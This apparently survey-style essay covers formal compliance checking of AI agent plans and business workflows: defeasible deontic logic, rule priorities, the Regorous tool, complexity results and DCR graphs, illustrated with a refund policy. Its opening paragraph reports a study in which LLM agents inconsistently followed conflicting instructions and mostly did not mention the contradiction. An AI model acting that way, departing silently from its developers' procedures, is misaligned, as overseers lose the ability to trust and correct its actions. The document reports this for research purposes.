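Leaving the language model to resolve the conflict is probably the worst option. Even a clearly stated priority is unreliable when it exists only in the prompt. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 52 tasks in which a stored note about the user contradicted a procedure written by the developer. In one example, the note forbids database migrations without the user's approval, and the procedure orders an immediate migration. Over 1,383 runs, the models did not consistently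 follow either source, and the result depended partly on which text was closer to the task. In 89% of runs, the agent did not mention the contradiction. An instruction that the procedure takes absolute precedence helped the two stronger models, but they still failed to follow the procedure in 3–10% of runs. The same instruction made the smallest model less compliant in two of the four kinds of conflict.

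For a payment, it makes sense to block the call and immediately send the conflict to a person, along with the names of the two rules and the date the refund is due. The person's answer should then be added to the policy as a priority between them. Otherwise, the same conflict will recur with the next customer under review.

### Strong and weak permission

The problem with the fraud review arises because "permitted" can mean two things. Governatori and colleagues call an action *weakly* permitted if the program does not derive a prohibition on it, and *strongly* permitted if a norm explicitly allows it. The program can derive a strong permission only if a permission rule applies and every applicable obligation rule requiring the opposite is weaker than some applicable rule supporting the permission. Permissions do not conflict with each other, so an agent can have strong permission both to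 send a spare part and not to send one.

European data-protection law relies on strong permissions. In the hospital process that Amantea and colleagues checked, one rule with no premises forbids all processing of personal data. Another permits processing once the patient has consented, and a stated priority places the permission above the ban. Exceptions like this need a permission rule, written with ⇒P. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a road sign that permits U-turns at a traffic light. If the exception were written as an obligation, with ⇒O, and given priority, every driver who saw the sign would have to turn around.

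A checker should require more than weak permission before any call that is hard to undo. Copying the hospital's approach by adding a general ban on payments, ⇒O ¬*pay*, with R3 ranked above it, does not achieve this in the fraud-review case. R3 is still an applicable rule in favour of paying and no rule is stronger than it, so the program still derives no prohibition. The default has to be outside the logic, in the software that reads the result and lets a call through only if it finds a positive reason.

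The checker should accept either a strong permission or a derived obligation as a positive reason to allow an action. In Governatori and colleagues' logic, an obligation to pay implies only a weak permission to pay. A checker that required strong permission would therefore block refunds that the retailer is obliged to make, unless the policy author had written a matching permission for each one.

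### Obligations that arise from a breach

The compensation operator ⊗ puts R4's deadline and its €20 credit into one rule:

O*pay* ⇒O *pay_by_day_14* ⊗ *credit*

The premise O*pay* means that the program has already concluded that the retailer must pay. Paying by day 14 is then obligatory. If the facts show that the retailer missed the deadline, the program moves to the next obligation in the chain and concludes that the retailer must give the credit. A retailer that gives it counts as compliant, though less perfectly than one that paid on time. If the deadline and the credit were in two separate rules, the same retailer would have broken the deadline rule even though it obeyed the credit rule. Governatori and colleagues give an example of a longer chain, in which a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, or else with 5% interest, or else with 10%.

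Under R4, a late retailer must "also" give the credit, but the chain, read by itself, is satisfied by the credit alone. R3 closes this loophole if it stays in force after the deadline. Another way to close it is to use Governatori's definition of a compensation as a set of obligations, all of which the offender must meet. The set for R4 would contain both the late refund and the credit. A breach of either can have its own compensation, although Governatori notes that a stricter definition can rule this out.

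R4 has the premise O*pay*, so it applies only when the program concludes that the retailer must pay. The program does not conclude this while R3 and R5 clash, so the 14-day deadline disappears. The policy never specified whether a fraud review pauses the deadline, and writing R4 this way settles the question by accident. The company also has to decide how to treat plans that include a late payment and a €20 credit, which pass the check. If it means the credit as an apology and does not want agents to treat it as a price for paying late, it should have the checker report compensated breaches separately.

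Simpler deontic logics cannot handle such obligations. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this with a puzzle in 1963, which can be adapted to the retailer:

1. The retailer ought to pay by day 14.
2. It ought to be the case that if the retailer pays by day 14, it gives no credit.
3. If the retailer does not pay by day 14, it ought to give a credit.
4. The retailer does not pay by day 14.

These statements seem consistent, and the retailer clearly owes a credit. In standard deontic logic, however, "ought" means "true in every ideal world". By statement 1, the retailer pays on time in every ideal world, and by statement 2, it gives no credit in those worlds, so it ought not to give a credit. But statements 3 and 4 imply that it ought to give one. The logic does not allow both, so the four statements contradict each other under it.

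Rewriting the conditionals doesn't help. If statement 2 becomes "if the retailer pays by day 14, it ought to give no credit", it follows from statement 4 and adds nothing, because classical logic treats any conditional with a false "if" part as true. If statement 3 instead becomes "it ought to be the case that if the retailer does not pay by day 14, it gives a credit", it follows from statement 1 for a similar reason, and the program can no longer derive that the retailer owes a credit.

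*PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee et al., 2026) describes defeasible deontic logic as the established response to such paradoxes. It avoids this one by separating obligations from facts. A rule against giving a credit after a punctual payment applies only if *pay_by_day_14* is a recorded fact, and an obligation to pay on time does not make it one. The rule therefore does not apply to the late retailer, and the chain in R4 leads to the credit. Another family of logics ranks possible worlds from better to worse. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* describes their treatment of obligations after a breach as elegant, but notes that they struggle to derive a concrete obligation once the facts are known, which a checker of agent plans has to do constantly.

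The same features resolve Governatori's privacy-law example, which the simplest translation into temporal logic got wrong. The act becomes four rules, with each permission ranked above the corresponding prohibition:

- ⇒O ¬*collect_personal* ⊗ *destroy*
- *court_order* ⇒P *collect_personal*
- ⇒O ¬*collect_medical*
- P*collect_personal* ⇒P *collect_medical*

The company has no court order, so the program derives a prohibition on collecting personal information, and destroying the information repairs that breach. The last rule applies only if the program derives a permission to collect personal information. It derives none, so the ban on collecting medical information stands and the company has broken it, as the lawyers said. If parliament later allows collection with the person's consent, the author adds a permission rule for consent and ranks it above the ban. The rule about medical information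 does not need to change, because its premise mentions the permission and not the court order.

### Where priorities come from

Someone still has to supply the priorities. Lawyers traditionally use three principles, each of which requires different information.

If the more specific rule wins, a program has to compare the conditions of the two rules. One rule is more specific if it covers only cases that the other also covers. Neither R2 nor R3 is more specific, because some late requests concern goods that work and some faulty goods come back on time. The words "whatever the date" in R3 show that it should win. Comparing conditions may also require a hierarchy of concepts. Joshi and colleagues use one for medical data, in which a paediatric cancer record is a kind of health record and a health record is a kind of protected information.

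To apply the principle that the higher rule wins, the program has to know each rule's source and how the sources rank. If R3 restates consumer law and R2 is the shop's own policy, R3 wins. If R5 comes from a law against money laundering, it may have the same rank as R3, in which case the principle doesn't resolve their conflict.

The principle that the later rule wins requires a date for each rule, which a handbook with one date on its cover does not provide. Someone also has to decide whether a reworded clause counts as new.

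The principles can also disagree, for example when a company issues a broad new rule that clashes with a narrow old one. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* ranks specificity above version, so the old rule would win if the two had equal priority numbers and the same effect. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) combines the principles differently depending on the kind of norm. A later obligation or permission creates an exception to an earlier prohibition that covers at least the same cases. A prohibition creates an exception to a strictly broader obligation or permission, regardless of which came first.

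Ranking rules by automatic principles saves work, but it can produce priorities that nobody intended. In AgenticRei, the policy writer instead names the two conflicting rules and states which one takes priority. Joshi and colleagues regard this statement as part of the policy, so a higher authority can control who may change it and an auditor can see which priority decided a case. The extra work seems worthwhile for the few rules that govern payments.

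### Priorities or a hand-written "unless"

An author could do without priorities and write every exception into the rule it limits. R2 would then forbid a late refund "unless the goods are faulty":

*late*, ¬*faulty* ⇒O ¬*pay*

A reader can tell exactly when this rule applies from the rule alone. If the policy used priorities instead, the reader would have to search the rest of it for stronger rules.

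The hand-written version is harder to maintain. Suppose the retailer stops giving late refunds for faults the customer caused. With priorities, the author writes one new rule against paying in such cases and ranks it above R3. Without them, R3 needs an "unless" for late requests where the customer caused the fault, and the exception in R2 has to change from "unless the goods are faulty" to "unless the goods are faulty and the customer did not cause the fault". If the author forgets to edit R3, R2 and R3 clash over these requests. If the author forgets to edit R2, neither rule covers them, and paying becomes weakly permitted. Amantea and colleagues' hospital rules show the same advantage of priorities for a real law. The law also permits processing that a contract requires or that protects somebody's vital interests. Adding each of these exceptions took one new rule and one new priority, with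 no change to the general ban.

The two styles can also give opposite verdicts. Suppose the customer writes on day 45 without giving a reason and nobody has inspected the machine, so the only recorded fact is *late*. With priorities, R3 does not apply because no fault is recorded, so R2 forbids the payment. The hand-written R2 has ¬*faulty* as a premise, and in Governatori and colleagues' logic a negated premise must itself be a recorded fact. Nobody has recorded that the machine works, so this R2 does not apply and paying is weakly permitted. The verdicts agree if every relevant fact is recorded as true or false, or if the program treats missing facts as false, as a checker that sets each atom to true or false usually does.

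Language models sometimes write exceptions into a rule's premises without being asked. In one of Horner and colleagues' tests, a model translated a clause on when a telecom company may close a complaint into four permissions, followed by a prohibition whose premises negated the condition of each permission. Horner and colleagues marked the prohibition as faulty because the single premise *complaint* would have been enough.

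An organization can use both styles. Neufeld and colleagues built a program that translates defeasible rules into temporal formulas, in effect writing out each "unless" automatically. Policy writers can therefore maintain short rules with priorities and give the checker the expanded version.

Expanding the rules can take a lot of computation, but reasoning with them directly takes little. For propositional rules, meaning rules without variables, Governatori and colleagues prove that the time needed to derive all conclusions grows linearly with the size of the rule set, measured as the number of rules plus the number of times that atoms, negated or not, occur in them. Their algorithm removes premises that the facts establish and deletes rules whose premises fail. When a rule has no premises left and stronger rules override all the rules that conflict with it, the algorithm records its conclusion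 and simplifies the remaining rules again. Every step removes something permanently, so the total work is at most a fixed multiple of the rule set's original size.

The linear bound applies to one set of facts. A plan with many branches produces many sets, and the program may have to repeat the calculation for each. Rules with variables also need a separate copy for every order or account they could apply to.

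### Language models and agents since 2025

Some recent projects use language models to write defeasible rules, and others use such rules to constrain agents. Horner and colleagues had models write rules for part of the Australian telecommunications code. Experts had written 52 rules for the passages in the test. A fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of the best set-ups, wrote 45 rules, of which 36 fully matched an expert's rule in meaning. All the models' labels for obligation, permission and prohibition were correct. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The experiment left out priorities between rules because few occurred in the data, so it provides no evidence on whether a model can recognize which of two conflicting rules should override the other.

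*LOGicalThought* (2025) prompts a language model to label conflicting rules and state explicitly which one overrides the other. A logic engine then applies these statements. Kaewsawee et al. also have a language model record which rules override which, but their system does not yet use these records in its reasoning.

AgenticRei covers more of what the refund policy needs. In an example much like R1, a payments agent may not make a high-value payment on its own authority. Approval from a named treasury officer creates a permission that takes priority over the ban. Payments above a reporting threshold also create a duty to file a report within 15 days, unless the recipient belongs to an exempt class. When the engine allows a call, it attaches any such duty to the tool's result, and a separate component raises an alarm if the deadline passes. This helps with rules like R3 that an agent can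 break by doing nothing, although the agent still has to carry out the duty. A prototype made each decision in under 10 milliseconds. Joshi and colleagues report no compliance rates, so it is unclear how much the engine would improve an agent's behaviour.

The most detailed figures come from the robot arm, which uses no language model but applies defeasible deontic logic to plans before acting. Waldner and colleagues ran each version of the arm 400 times. The version that discarded every planned push it predicted would break the law kept the cube out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as the same planner without rules. It completed its task in 66.2% of runs, compared with 99.8% without rules. Each legal decision took 16.6 milliseconds, while planning each push took 12.5 seconds.

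Most of the remaining violations came from wrong facts. With perfect information about the cube's position, the same rules kept the arm compliant 93% of the time. Adding a safety margin around the cube raised the ordinary version's compliance from 64.7% to 88.7%. Position errors also triggered the compensation rule by mistake. The rule required the arm to move the cube out of the forbidden cell, but in 68 of the 129 cases where it was triggered, the cube was not in that cell. A refund agent can fail in the same way. If it records a working machine as *faulty* because a customer claimed this in an email, the logic will correctly derive an obligation to give a refund.

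## How a workflow is checked against rules

Defeasible rules give a verdict for one set of facts, but in a workflow the facts change with every task. A refund that R1 forbids before the manager's approval is allowed afterward. *A conceptually rich model of business process compliance* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2010) describes a method for tracking both facts and obligations through a workflow, which Governatori later built into a tool called Regorous. The tool needs a BPMN diagram, a set of rules in a defeasible deontic logic, and an effect label on each task listing what is true once the task is complete. The label on *Pay*, for instance, is *paid*. Without these labels, a program cannot connect the diagram to the rules, because a task's name is only text.

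### The procedure

Governatori describes the check as a loop, which comes to six steps:

1. Derive a trace from the diagram by following the arrows and choosing one branch at each split.
2. Take the next task in the trace and add its effects to the state, meaning the facts that are true so far. If a new effect contradicts an old fact, it replaces that fact. Everything else stays.
3. Give the state to a rule engine, which works out the obligations that begin at this task. Add any obligations still open from the task before.
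4. Compare each obligation with the state. It may be met, broken or still open, and an open one carries forward to the next task. If it is broken and has a compensation, the compensation comes into force.
5. Continue to the end of the trace, then start again with another trace until none are left.
6. Report the result. For a failure, Regorous lists the trace, the task, the rule and the obligation.

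Step 2 has a short formula. If *S* is the old state and *E* the set of new effects, the new state is

(*S* \ {¬*e* : *e* ∈ *E*}) ∪ *E*,

where ¬¬*a* counts as *a*. In words, remove the opposite of every new effect, then add the new effects.

### A refund workflow, by hand

Suppose the retailer draws a workflow for faulty goods that cost more than €500. A clerk opens the case, and the workflow splits into three branches. On the ordinary branch, the manager approves the refund and the clerk pays it. On the slow branch, the manager approves the refund only after day 14, so the clerk pays late and adds the €20 credit. On the fast branch, which is for long-standing customers, the clerk pays immediately and gets approval afterwards. All three branches end when the clerk closes the case.

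| Task or event | Effect label |
|---|---|
| Open case | *over_limit*, *faulty*, ¬*approved*, ¬*paid* |
| Get approval | *approved* |
| Pay | *paid* |
| Day 14 passes | *day_14_over* |
| Give credit | *credit* |
| Close case | none |

The retailer's rule R1 requires *approved* to be true at the step where the clerk pays a sum over the limit. If R1 were written as a ban on paying, it would conflict with R3. Under R3 and R4, opening a case on faulty goods obliges the retailer to pay by day 14. If the retailer misses that date, it owes both the late refund and the credit.

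The fast track gives this trace:

| Task | State afterwards | Obligations in force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open case | *over_limit*, *faulty*, ¬*approved*, ¬*paid* | pay by day 14 | open, carries forward |
| Pay | *over_limit*, *faulty*, ¬*approved*, *paid* | pay by day 14; approval at this step | payment met, approval broken |
| Get approval | *over_limit*, *faulty*, *approved*, *paid* | none | – |
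| Close case | no change | none | – |

R1 has no compensation, so the later approval does not repair the breach. The report would list this trace, the task *Pay*, R1 and the missing approval. The ordinary branch ends in the same state, so a program that checked only the final state of each trace would pass both.

On the slow branch, the state still contains ¬*paid* when day 14 passes, so the retailer has broken the obligation to pay on time and the two compensations come into force. Both remain unfulfilled while the manager approves the refund. *Pay* then satisfies R1 and the late refund, and *Give credit* satisfies the other compensation. Regorous counts this trace as compliant because the retailer has repaired the breach.

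A workflow is fully compliant if every trace obeys the rules and partially compliant if at least one does. The retailer's workflow is only partially compliant, but swapping two tasks on the fast track would make it fully compliant. In the Regorous papers, Governatori uses a third term, "weakly compliant", both for a trace whose breaches have all been compensated and for a workflow with at least one compliant trace.

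A retailer wants full compliance, because partial compliance means only that staff can obey the policy if they end up on the right branch. An agent that chooses between two ways of paying can delete the noncompliant one from its plan. But if the branch depends on the manager's answer, the agent needs a compliant way to continue whatever she decides.

### What the labels assume

A wrong label can make a bad workflow pass the check. *Get approval* is labeled with the effect *approved*, which is correct only if the manager always agrees. A more careful analyst would split the workflow after her answer and put *approved* on the branch where she agrees. If the task just sends her an email, every branch with that task before *Pay* would pass the check on R1 even if she never replied.

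Effects missing from a label are harder to spot. An effect stays in the state until a later label contradicts it, so labels must record what each task undoes as well as what it achieves. Suppose the manager approves €620 and a later task, *Revise amount*, raises the refund to €900. Unless the label on that task includes ¬*approved*, the old approval remains in the state and R1 appears satisfied.

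The rules and the labels must also use the same terms. If R1 is triggered by *high_value* but the label contains *over_limit*, the rule never applies and every trace passes. If R1 requires *manager_approval* but the label contains *approved*, every large payment fails, and someone will soon notice. A useful test therefore checks that each fact that triggers a rule appears in at least one label or follows from the labels by another rule.

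Matching tasks to legal terms takes legal judgement as well as consistent spelling. *Semantic Business Process Regulatory Compliance Checking Using LegalRuleML* (Governatori, Hashmi and colleagues, 2016) uses the Australian telecommunications code, which defines a complaint as an expression of dissatisfaction to which the customer expects a response. A first call to report a fault is not necessarily a complaint, but it becomes one if the customer wants the company to treat it that way. If the company is unsure, it has to ask. An analyst who labels the task *Take call* with *complaint* is therefore judging that the call meets the legal definition.

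Definition rules can derive some of the code's terms from simpler facts. Of the 176 rules that Governatori reports for the code's section on complaints, 33 only define terms. People still have to write those rules, and López and Hildebrandt found that most compliance frameworks rely on manual work to resolve ambiguities in the source text.

### Why checking every trace is hard

Checking a single trace takes little time. *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen) shows that the time is at most proportional to the product of the number of tasks, the number of obligations, and the time needed to evaluate one condition. Checking every trace can still take a long time, because the number of traces can grow exponentially with the size of the diagram.

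The paper shows that checking full compliance is coNP-complete, so even a method that avoids going through the traces one by one is unlikely to be fast in every case. "Fast" here means running in polynomial time, where the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. For a problem in coNP, a "no" answer has a short proof, in this case one trace that breaks a rule, but a "yes" may have no short proof. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in coNP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any coNP-complete problem.

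The proof turns a known hard problem into a compliance check:

1. Take a logical formula with 30 variables, each true or false. Deciding whether such formulas are true under every combination of values is a standard coNP-complete problem.
2. Draw a workflow with a two-way split for each variable. The task on one side makes the variable true, and the task on the other side makes it false. Add one last task, *test*. The whole workflow has 61 tasks.
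3. Write a single obligation, under which the formula must be true after *test*.
4. There are 2³⁰ combinations of values, or about a billion, and each occurs in some trace. The workflow is fully compliant exactly when the formula is true for all of them.
5. A fast compliance checker would therefore also be a fast method for the formula problem.

An office workflow has the same structure if it establishes several facts in turn (such as whether the machine is faulty, whether the account is under review, and whether the customer has had a refund before) and a rule then depends on a combination of them. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* obtains the same result for a single obligation that is in force from start to finish, so the result does not depend on deadlines or triggers.

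Partial compliance is hard for a different reason. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues start from the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every node exactly once. They create one task per node and put the tasks on parallel branches, so the workflow allows them in any order (3,628,800 orders for ten tasks). For each pair of nodes with no direct link, an obligation forbids doing the second task immediately after the first. A trace therefore complies exactly when its order of tasks is a valid route. Since deciding whether such a route exists is NP-complete, so is partial compliance.

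*Proving Regulatory Compliance* shows how the difficulty of checking a workflow depends on how expressive the rules are. The simplest rules use a single fact, such as *faulty*, for each trigger, requirement and deadline. More expressive rules can combine facts, as in "late and not faulty".

| Question | Single facts | Combinations of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | polynomial | coNP-complete |
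| Partial compliance, one obligation always in force | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Partial compliance, one obligation with a trigger | unknown as of 2022 | NP-complete |
| Partial compliance, several obligations | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Proving that every trace of a workflow obeys all the rules can be easier than finding one trace that does, because a program can check full compliance one rule at a time. If every trace obeys each of five rules, then every trace obeys all five. Partial compliance requires a single trace that obeys all five, but separate checks might each find a different trace.

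### The restricted case and what it leaves out

*Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest, 2020) gives a polynomial-time method for checking full compliance with single-fact rules. The method searches for a pattern that amounts to a breach, without listing the traces. For R1, the pattern is a task that sets *approved* to false, followed by a large payment, with no task in between that sets *approved* to true.

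The method first redraws the workflow as a tree. The tasks are the leaves, and each inner node combines the parts below it in sequence, as alternatives or in parallel. For each task that triggers the obligation, here each *Pay*, the method deletes the alternatives that cannot occur with it. It then moves up from that task to the root, keeping at each node only a summary of what the surrounding tasks can contribute to the pattern, such as "can leave approval missing". Among alternatives, it discards any summary that is strictly less useful for completing a breach than another. There are only a few possible summaries, so the work at each node stays small however many traces pass through it. On the fast track, the method starts at *Pay*, finds no approval earlier on the branch, reaches *Open case* with its label ¬*approved*, and reports a breach.

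These restrictions exclude a good deal of the refund policy. R1 as written has two triggers, a payment and an amount over the limit. An analyst can merge them by labeling the task *large_payment*, but only if the amount is known when the task is labeled. R2 also ends up with a combination, "late and not faulty", because the method has no priorities between rules and so can't treat the exception as a separate rule. The method also has no compensations, so it can't express R4's credit.

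The workflow must have no loops, and its branches must be properly nested, so that a split inside one branch closes before that branch ends. Most real workflows meet the nesting requirement. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues cite a count of 604 workflows in a reference collection from the software company SAP, of which 406 were properly structured and another 78 could be redrawn that way, together about 80%.

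### Loops, parallel branches and data

The diagram's shape determines how fast the number of traces grows. Ten two-way splits give 1,024 traces if the branches of each split rejoin before the next split begins. If the branches never rejoin, ten splits give only 11 traces, because each split adds one more ending.

Parallel branches multiply the orders in which tasks can happen. Two branches of five tasks each can interleave in 252 ways. Some early tools saved time by examining each branch separately, but according to Colombo Tosatto and colleagues, these tools do not consider the interleavings. They can therefore miss violations of rules about order. If the retailer puts *Get approval* and *Pay* on parallel branches, each branch looks harmless by itself, but the clerk may pay before the manager approves.

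Governatori's *A Short Introduction to the Regorous Compliance by Design Methodology* explains that Regorous unfolds every loop once because a loop allows any number of traces. This catches most ordering mistakes but can miss breaches that build up over repeated passes. For example, if a loop pays €200 each time and R1 covers the total, the total passes €500 on the third payment, which Regorous would not examine. Model checking does not need to limit the number of passes if the state is a fixed list of true-or-false facts, but a running total can't be represented by such a list unless someone sets a maximum.

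Data values add cases that the workflow itself does not show. The amount is not yet known at design time, so the checker has to consider amounts above and below €500. The 30-day limit in R2 doubles the number of cases, and the fraud review in R5 doubles it again. López and Hildebrandt list compliance of data among the unmet needs that researchers in the field report most often.

In practice the growth has been manageable. The largest workflow in Governatori's telecommunications trial had 41 tasks, two loops, 11 two-way splits and one three-way split. Ignoring loops and parallel tasks, those splits allow at most 6,144 traces. Regorous checked the workflow in about 40 seconds on an ordinary laptop of the time. Governatori later wrote that pilot projects in several industries seemed to show that the theoretical limits do not really affect practical use. He was judging his own tool, but the timing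 supports his view for workflows of this size.

### The cost for one short plan

The same procedure can check an agent's plan, since it only needs a sequence of labeled events. Checking a plan for a single task takes less computation because some facts are already known. For the coffee machine, the amount and the date are fixed, so the checker no longer has to consider separate cases for €500 and 30 days. Three yes-or-no questions remain: whether the agent can confirm the fault, whether the manager approves, and whether the account is under review. These allow at most eight traces. If each has eight steps, the checker calls the rule engine up to 64 times. At the 16.6 milliseconds per legal decision that Waldner and colleagues measured for their robot arm, this would take about a second, so coNP-completeness is not a practical obstacle for a plan like this. Reusing results for the steps that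 traces share would reduce the time further.

Two kinds of plan could still be hard to check. The first makes several tool calls at the same time, and six calls can run in 720 possible orders. Many of the calls will only look something up, and if no rule depends on their order, the checker can examine one order and skip the rest. It has to check both orders of an approval and a payment. The second kind loops over data the agent has not seen yet, such as "refund every faulty item on the account". The simplest remedy is to set a maximum number of repetitions and make the agent submit a new plan if it needs more.

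Labelling every plan by hand is impractical because the work grows with each new plan, so the labels have to be attached to the tools. The retail agent in τ²-bench has 13 tools, so a company with a similar agent could label each tool once and let the checker assemble the labels for every plan. Such a label is half of a tool contract, which states what must be true before a tool call and what will be true after it. The label also needs placeholders for the call's arguments, because *paid* is too vague when the agent handles several orders. A filled-in label would be *paid*(order 17, €620). Any mistake in a tool's label will affect every plan that uses the tool.

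## What compliance checking has achieved in organizations

A checker that works on a small refund workflow may be of little use to a company with hundreds of pages of rules. López and Hildebrandt reviewed how much formal methods had helped real organizations. They searched nine databases, found 5,018 results and kept 46 studies that check business processes against regulations. Their review appeared in 2024, but the search ended in September 2017, shortly before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect.

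### What the 46 studies tried

Of the 46 studies López and Hildebrandt reviewed, only 21 translated an actual regulation into formal rules. The other 25 were theoretical or referred to laws in general terms, and none of the 46 claimed to formalize a whole law. In 26 studies, they found no sign that anyone had used the proposed system. Only ten gave a role to compliance specialists, such as lawyers or compliance officers.

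People did most of the preparation by hand, writing the formal rules in 41 studies and drawing the workflows in 29. This work is useful only if the rules stay up to date, but just six studies dealt with changes in the law. Thirty-seven had no method for resolving conflicts between rules, such as when R2 forbids a refund that R3 requires.

López and Hildebrandt also graded each study by technology readiness level, a nine-point scale for how close a technology is to routine use. They grouped the levels in pairs because the grades are rough.

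| Level | Meaning | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | theory without experiments | 18 |
| 3–4 | tests on made-up examples | 11 |
| 5–6 | tests on real data, outside daily operations | 11 |
| 7–8 | tests in an operational setting | 6 |
| 9 | validated over a longer period of real use | 0 |

The six studies at levels 7–8 come from Dutch hospitals and town halls, Australian complaint handling, German insurance and Luxembourg's family benefits. Even so, López and Hildebrandt could not tell from the evidence whether any of the 46 systems helps organizations comply.

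There are fewer than 46 independent tests, because six studies use the same loan-approval process from one EU research project and three use the same Australian telecommunications code. But the review may understate how much companies use these tools. It left out company reports and later versions of each tool, and its search required terms such as "formal method". It would also miss a bank that bought a compliance checker and published nothing about it.

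### Checks made before execution

The most informative trial of pre-execution checking is Governatori's test of Regorous in May and June 2012. A revised Australian consumer code was due to take effect that September, and telecommunications companies would have to attest to their compliance each year. One company agreed to have its complaint handling checked. It had no workflow diagrams, so the researchers drew them with staff who knew the consumer code but had never modelled a process.

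The researchers translated the code's section on complaints by hand. The section has about 100 clauses, and the code defines about 120 terms. The resulting 176 rules needed only seven priorities, which suggests that the section has few exceptions like the one that lets R3 override R2.

The team first checked the company's existing practice, and Regorous found several areas where it would breach the new code. The company already knew about some of these, but others were new to its analysts, and Governatori reports that they were genuine breaches. The team then corrected the workflows and added new ones that the code required, bringing the total to six.

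This is good evidence that a formal check can find breaches that knowledgeable people have overlooked, but weaker evidence about how reliable the check is. Governatori, who developed Regorous, gives no count of breaches or false alarms and describes no separate search for breaches it missed. Some of the benefit may also have come from drawing the workflows for the first time. A group of experts checking the same diagrams against the code might have found many of the same problems.

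COMPAS, the EU project behind the loan-approval process, also worked through the case of an internet reseller, from taking orders to keeping the ledger. According to López and Hildebrandt, the researchers identified 52 compliance requirements from the Sarbanes–Oxley Act (an American law on company accounts), international information-security standards and internal policies. They turned these requirements into 118 controls, then generated rules in linear temporal logic from the controls. A control ties a risk to a constraint on the process. For R1, the risk might be that an employee pays a large refund to a friend, and the constraint that a manager must approve any large refund first.

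The reseller case shows that temporal logic can cover law, technical standards and house rules together. It also shows how much formalizing a policy can expand it, since each requirement needed more than two controls on average. The case provides little evidence about behaviour, because López and Hildebrandt place it at levels 5–6, below operational use.

Amantea and colleagues later tested Regorous on a workflow from a Turin hospital that treats some patients at home. They labelled the nurse's task of collecting consent with two facts, that the patient consents and that the hospital processes personal data. Regorous reported that the workflow complied with the GDPR rules they had written, and it reported a breach when they removed the consent from the label. This shows that the software applies the rules as intended, but they did not measure whether it improved the hospital's compliance.

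They did suggest a practical way to handle changes in the law. The hospital's legal department would maintain one file of rules that several workflows could share, while the operations department maintained the diagrams. When a law changed, the lawyers would edit the file and Regorous would identify the workflows that no longer complied. A company with many agents could divide the work similarly, with lawyers maintaining the rules and engineers maintaining the tool labels.

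All of these checks concern a design, which staff may not follow. López and Hildebrandt found no evidence that checking designs in advance had led to compliant execution, and only four of the 46 studies dealt with execution. Governatori accepts this limit and regards a compliant diagram as only a blueprint when people decide which tasks to do and when.

### Checks of past logs

Checking a log avoids this gap because the log records what people did, but it covers only the cases that arose. Three of the six studies at levels 7–8 checked past logs, probably in part because an organization can hand over a log without changing how anyone works.

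*Diagnostic Information for Compliance Checking of Temporal Compliance Requirements*, by Ramezani, Fahland and colleagues, presents a method that explains breaches as well as detecting them. The method represents each rule as a Petri net, a diagram in which moving tokens determine which steps may come next. Software then finds the sequence of steps allowed by the net that differs least from the recorded one. This comparison, called an alignment, explains the breach by showing where the two sequences differ.

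Suppose a log contains *open case, pay, get approval, close case*, and the software checks it against R1 alone. Adding an approval before the payment would make the trace compliant, and so would removing the payment. Each correction changes one step, so the software cannot determine whether the clerk forgot to get approval or made a payment that should never have happened. The analyst settles this by assigning a penalty to each kind of deviation, with lower penalties for common mistakes. The penalties affect only the explanation, since the trace breaks R1 either way.

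The software checks deadlines in a second pass, after aligning the order of events. If R4 requires payment by day 14 and the log records it on day 18, the software reports that the payment was four days late, which helps an auditor more than a bare "no". When a rule applies several times in one trace, there may be more than one way to pair the events, and pairing a payment with the wrong request could make it look late. Ramezani and colleagues try all the best alignments and keep the one with the fewest timing problems. This avoids false alarms, but it could hide a real delay if the log does not record which payment belongs to which request.

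López and Hildebrandt describe a test of the method on building-permit processes in five Dutch municipalities, with 1,408 cases in the logs. The municipalities followed different procedures under the same national law. Checking logs is useful here because one set of rules can cover all five municipalities without anyone first drawing a workflow for each.

*Compliance Checking of Data-Aware and Resource-Aware Compliance Requirements*, a companion paper by Ramezani, Gromov and colleagues, extends the method to data and staff. In one example, a bank requires one employee to check an applicant's credit and a different one to approve the loan, but the log shows that Luis did both. The software reports the breach and suggests that John should have given the approval. The same technique could test whether the person who approved a refund was a manager.

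The real log in this case came from the intensive care unit of a Dutch hospital. According to López and Hildebrandt, the researchers compared its 1,207 traces with a medical guideline on tube feeding, and specialists received statistics on the deviations. These statistics need medical interpretation because a doctor can have good reasons to depart from a guideline for a particular patient. A high number of deviations could mean careless treatment, an outdated guideline or unusually sick patients.

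The Luxembourg study is even larger, covering family allowances and parental leave for more than 160,000 people. It calculated each applicant's legal entitlement rather than checking a workflow, so it is closer to the 1986 program for British nationality than to a check of an agent's plan.

López and Hildebrandt note that extracting office logs requires considerable human effort, and someone then has to match event names to the terms in the rules. Agent logs should be easier to use, because the software can record every tool call with its name, arguments and time.

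### DCR graphs in Danish government

Researchers in Denmark avoid the gap between design and execution by running the rules themselves, so that there is no separate workflow to check. Their notation is the dynamic condition response graph, or DCR graph. Hildebrandt and Mukkamala (2011), in *Declarative Event-Based Workflow as Distributed Dynamic Condition Response Graphs*, based it on an industrial partner's workflow language and illustrated it with a workflow from a Danish hospital. The nodes are events, and the arrows between them represent four relations:

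- **Condition.** *Approve* is a condition for *pay*, so nobody can pay before the approval.
- **Response.** *Decide* is a response to *request*, so a decision is pending after every request.
- **Exclude.** *Open fraud review* excludes *pay*, which removes payment from the available events.
- **Include.** *Close fraud review* includes *pay* again.

Each event can also be limited to a role, so that only a manager can approve, for example. After every event, the software works out which events are possible and offers only those. A clerk using the retailer's fast track would not see the option to pay until after approval. A case can end properly only when no included event is still pending.

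These rules settle the clash between R3 and R5 in a way the retailer may not have intended. A confirmed fault makes *pay* pending, as R3 requires. If the fraud team then opens a review, *pay* is excluded and no longer prevents the case from ending. The case could therefore close with the customer unpaid and no sign of a breach. An author can prevent this by adding *close fraud review* as a response to *open fraud review*, which keeps the case open until the review is over.

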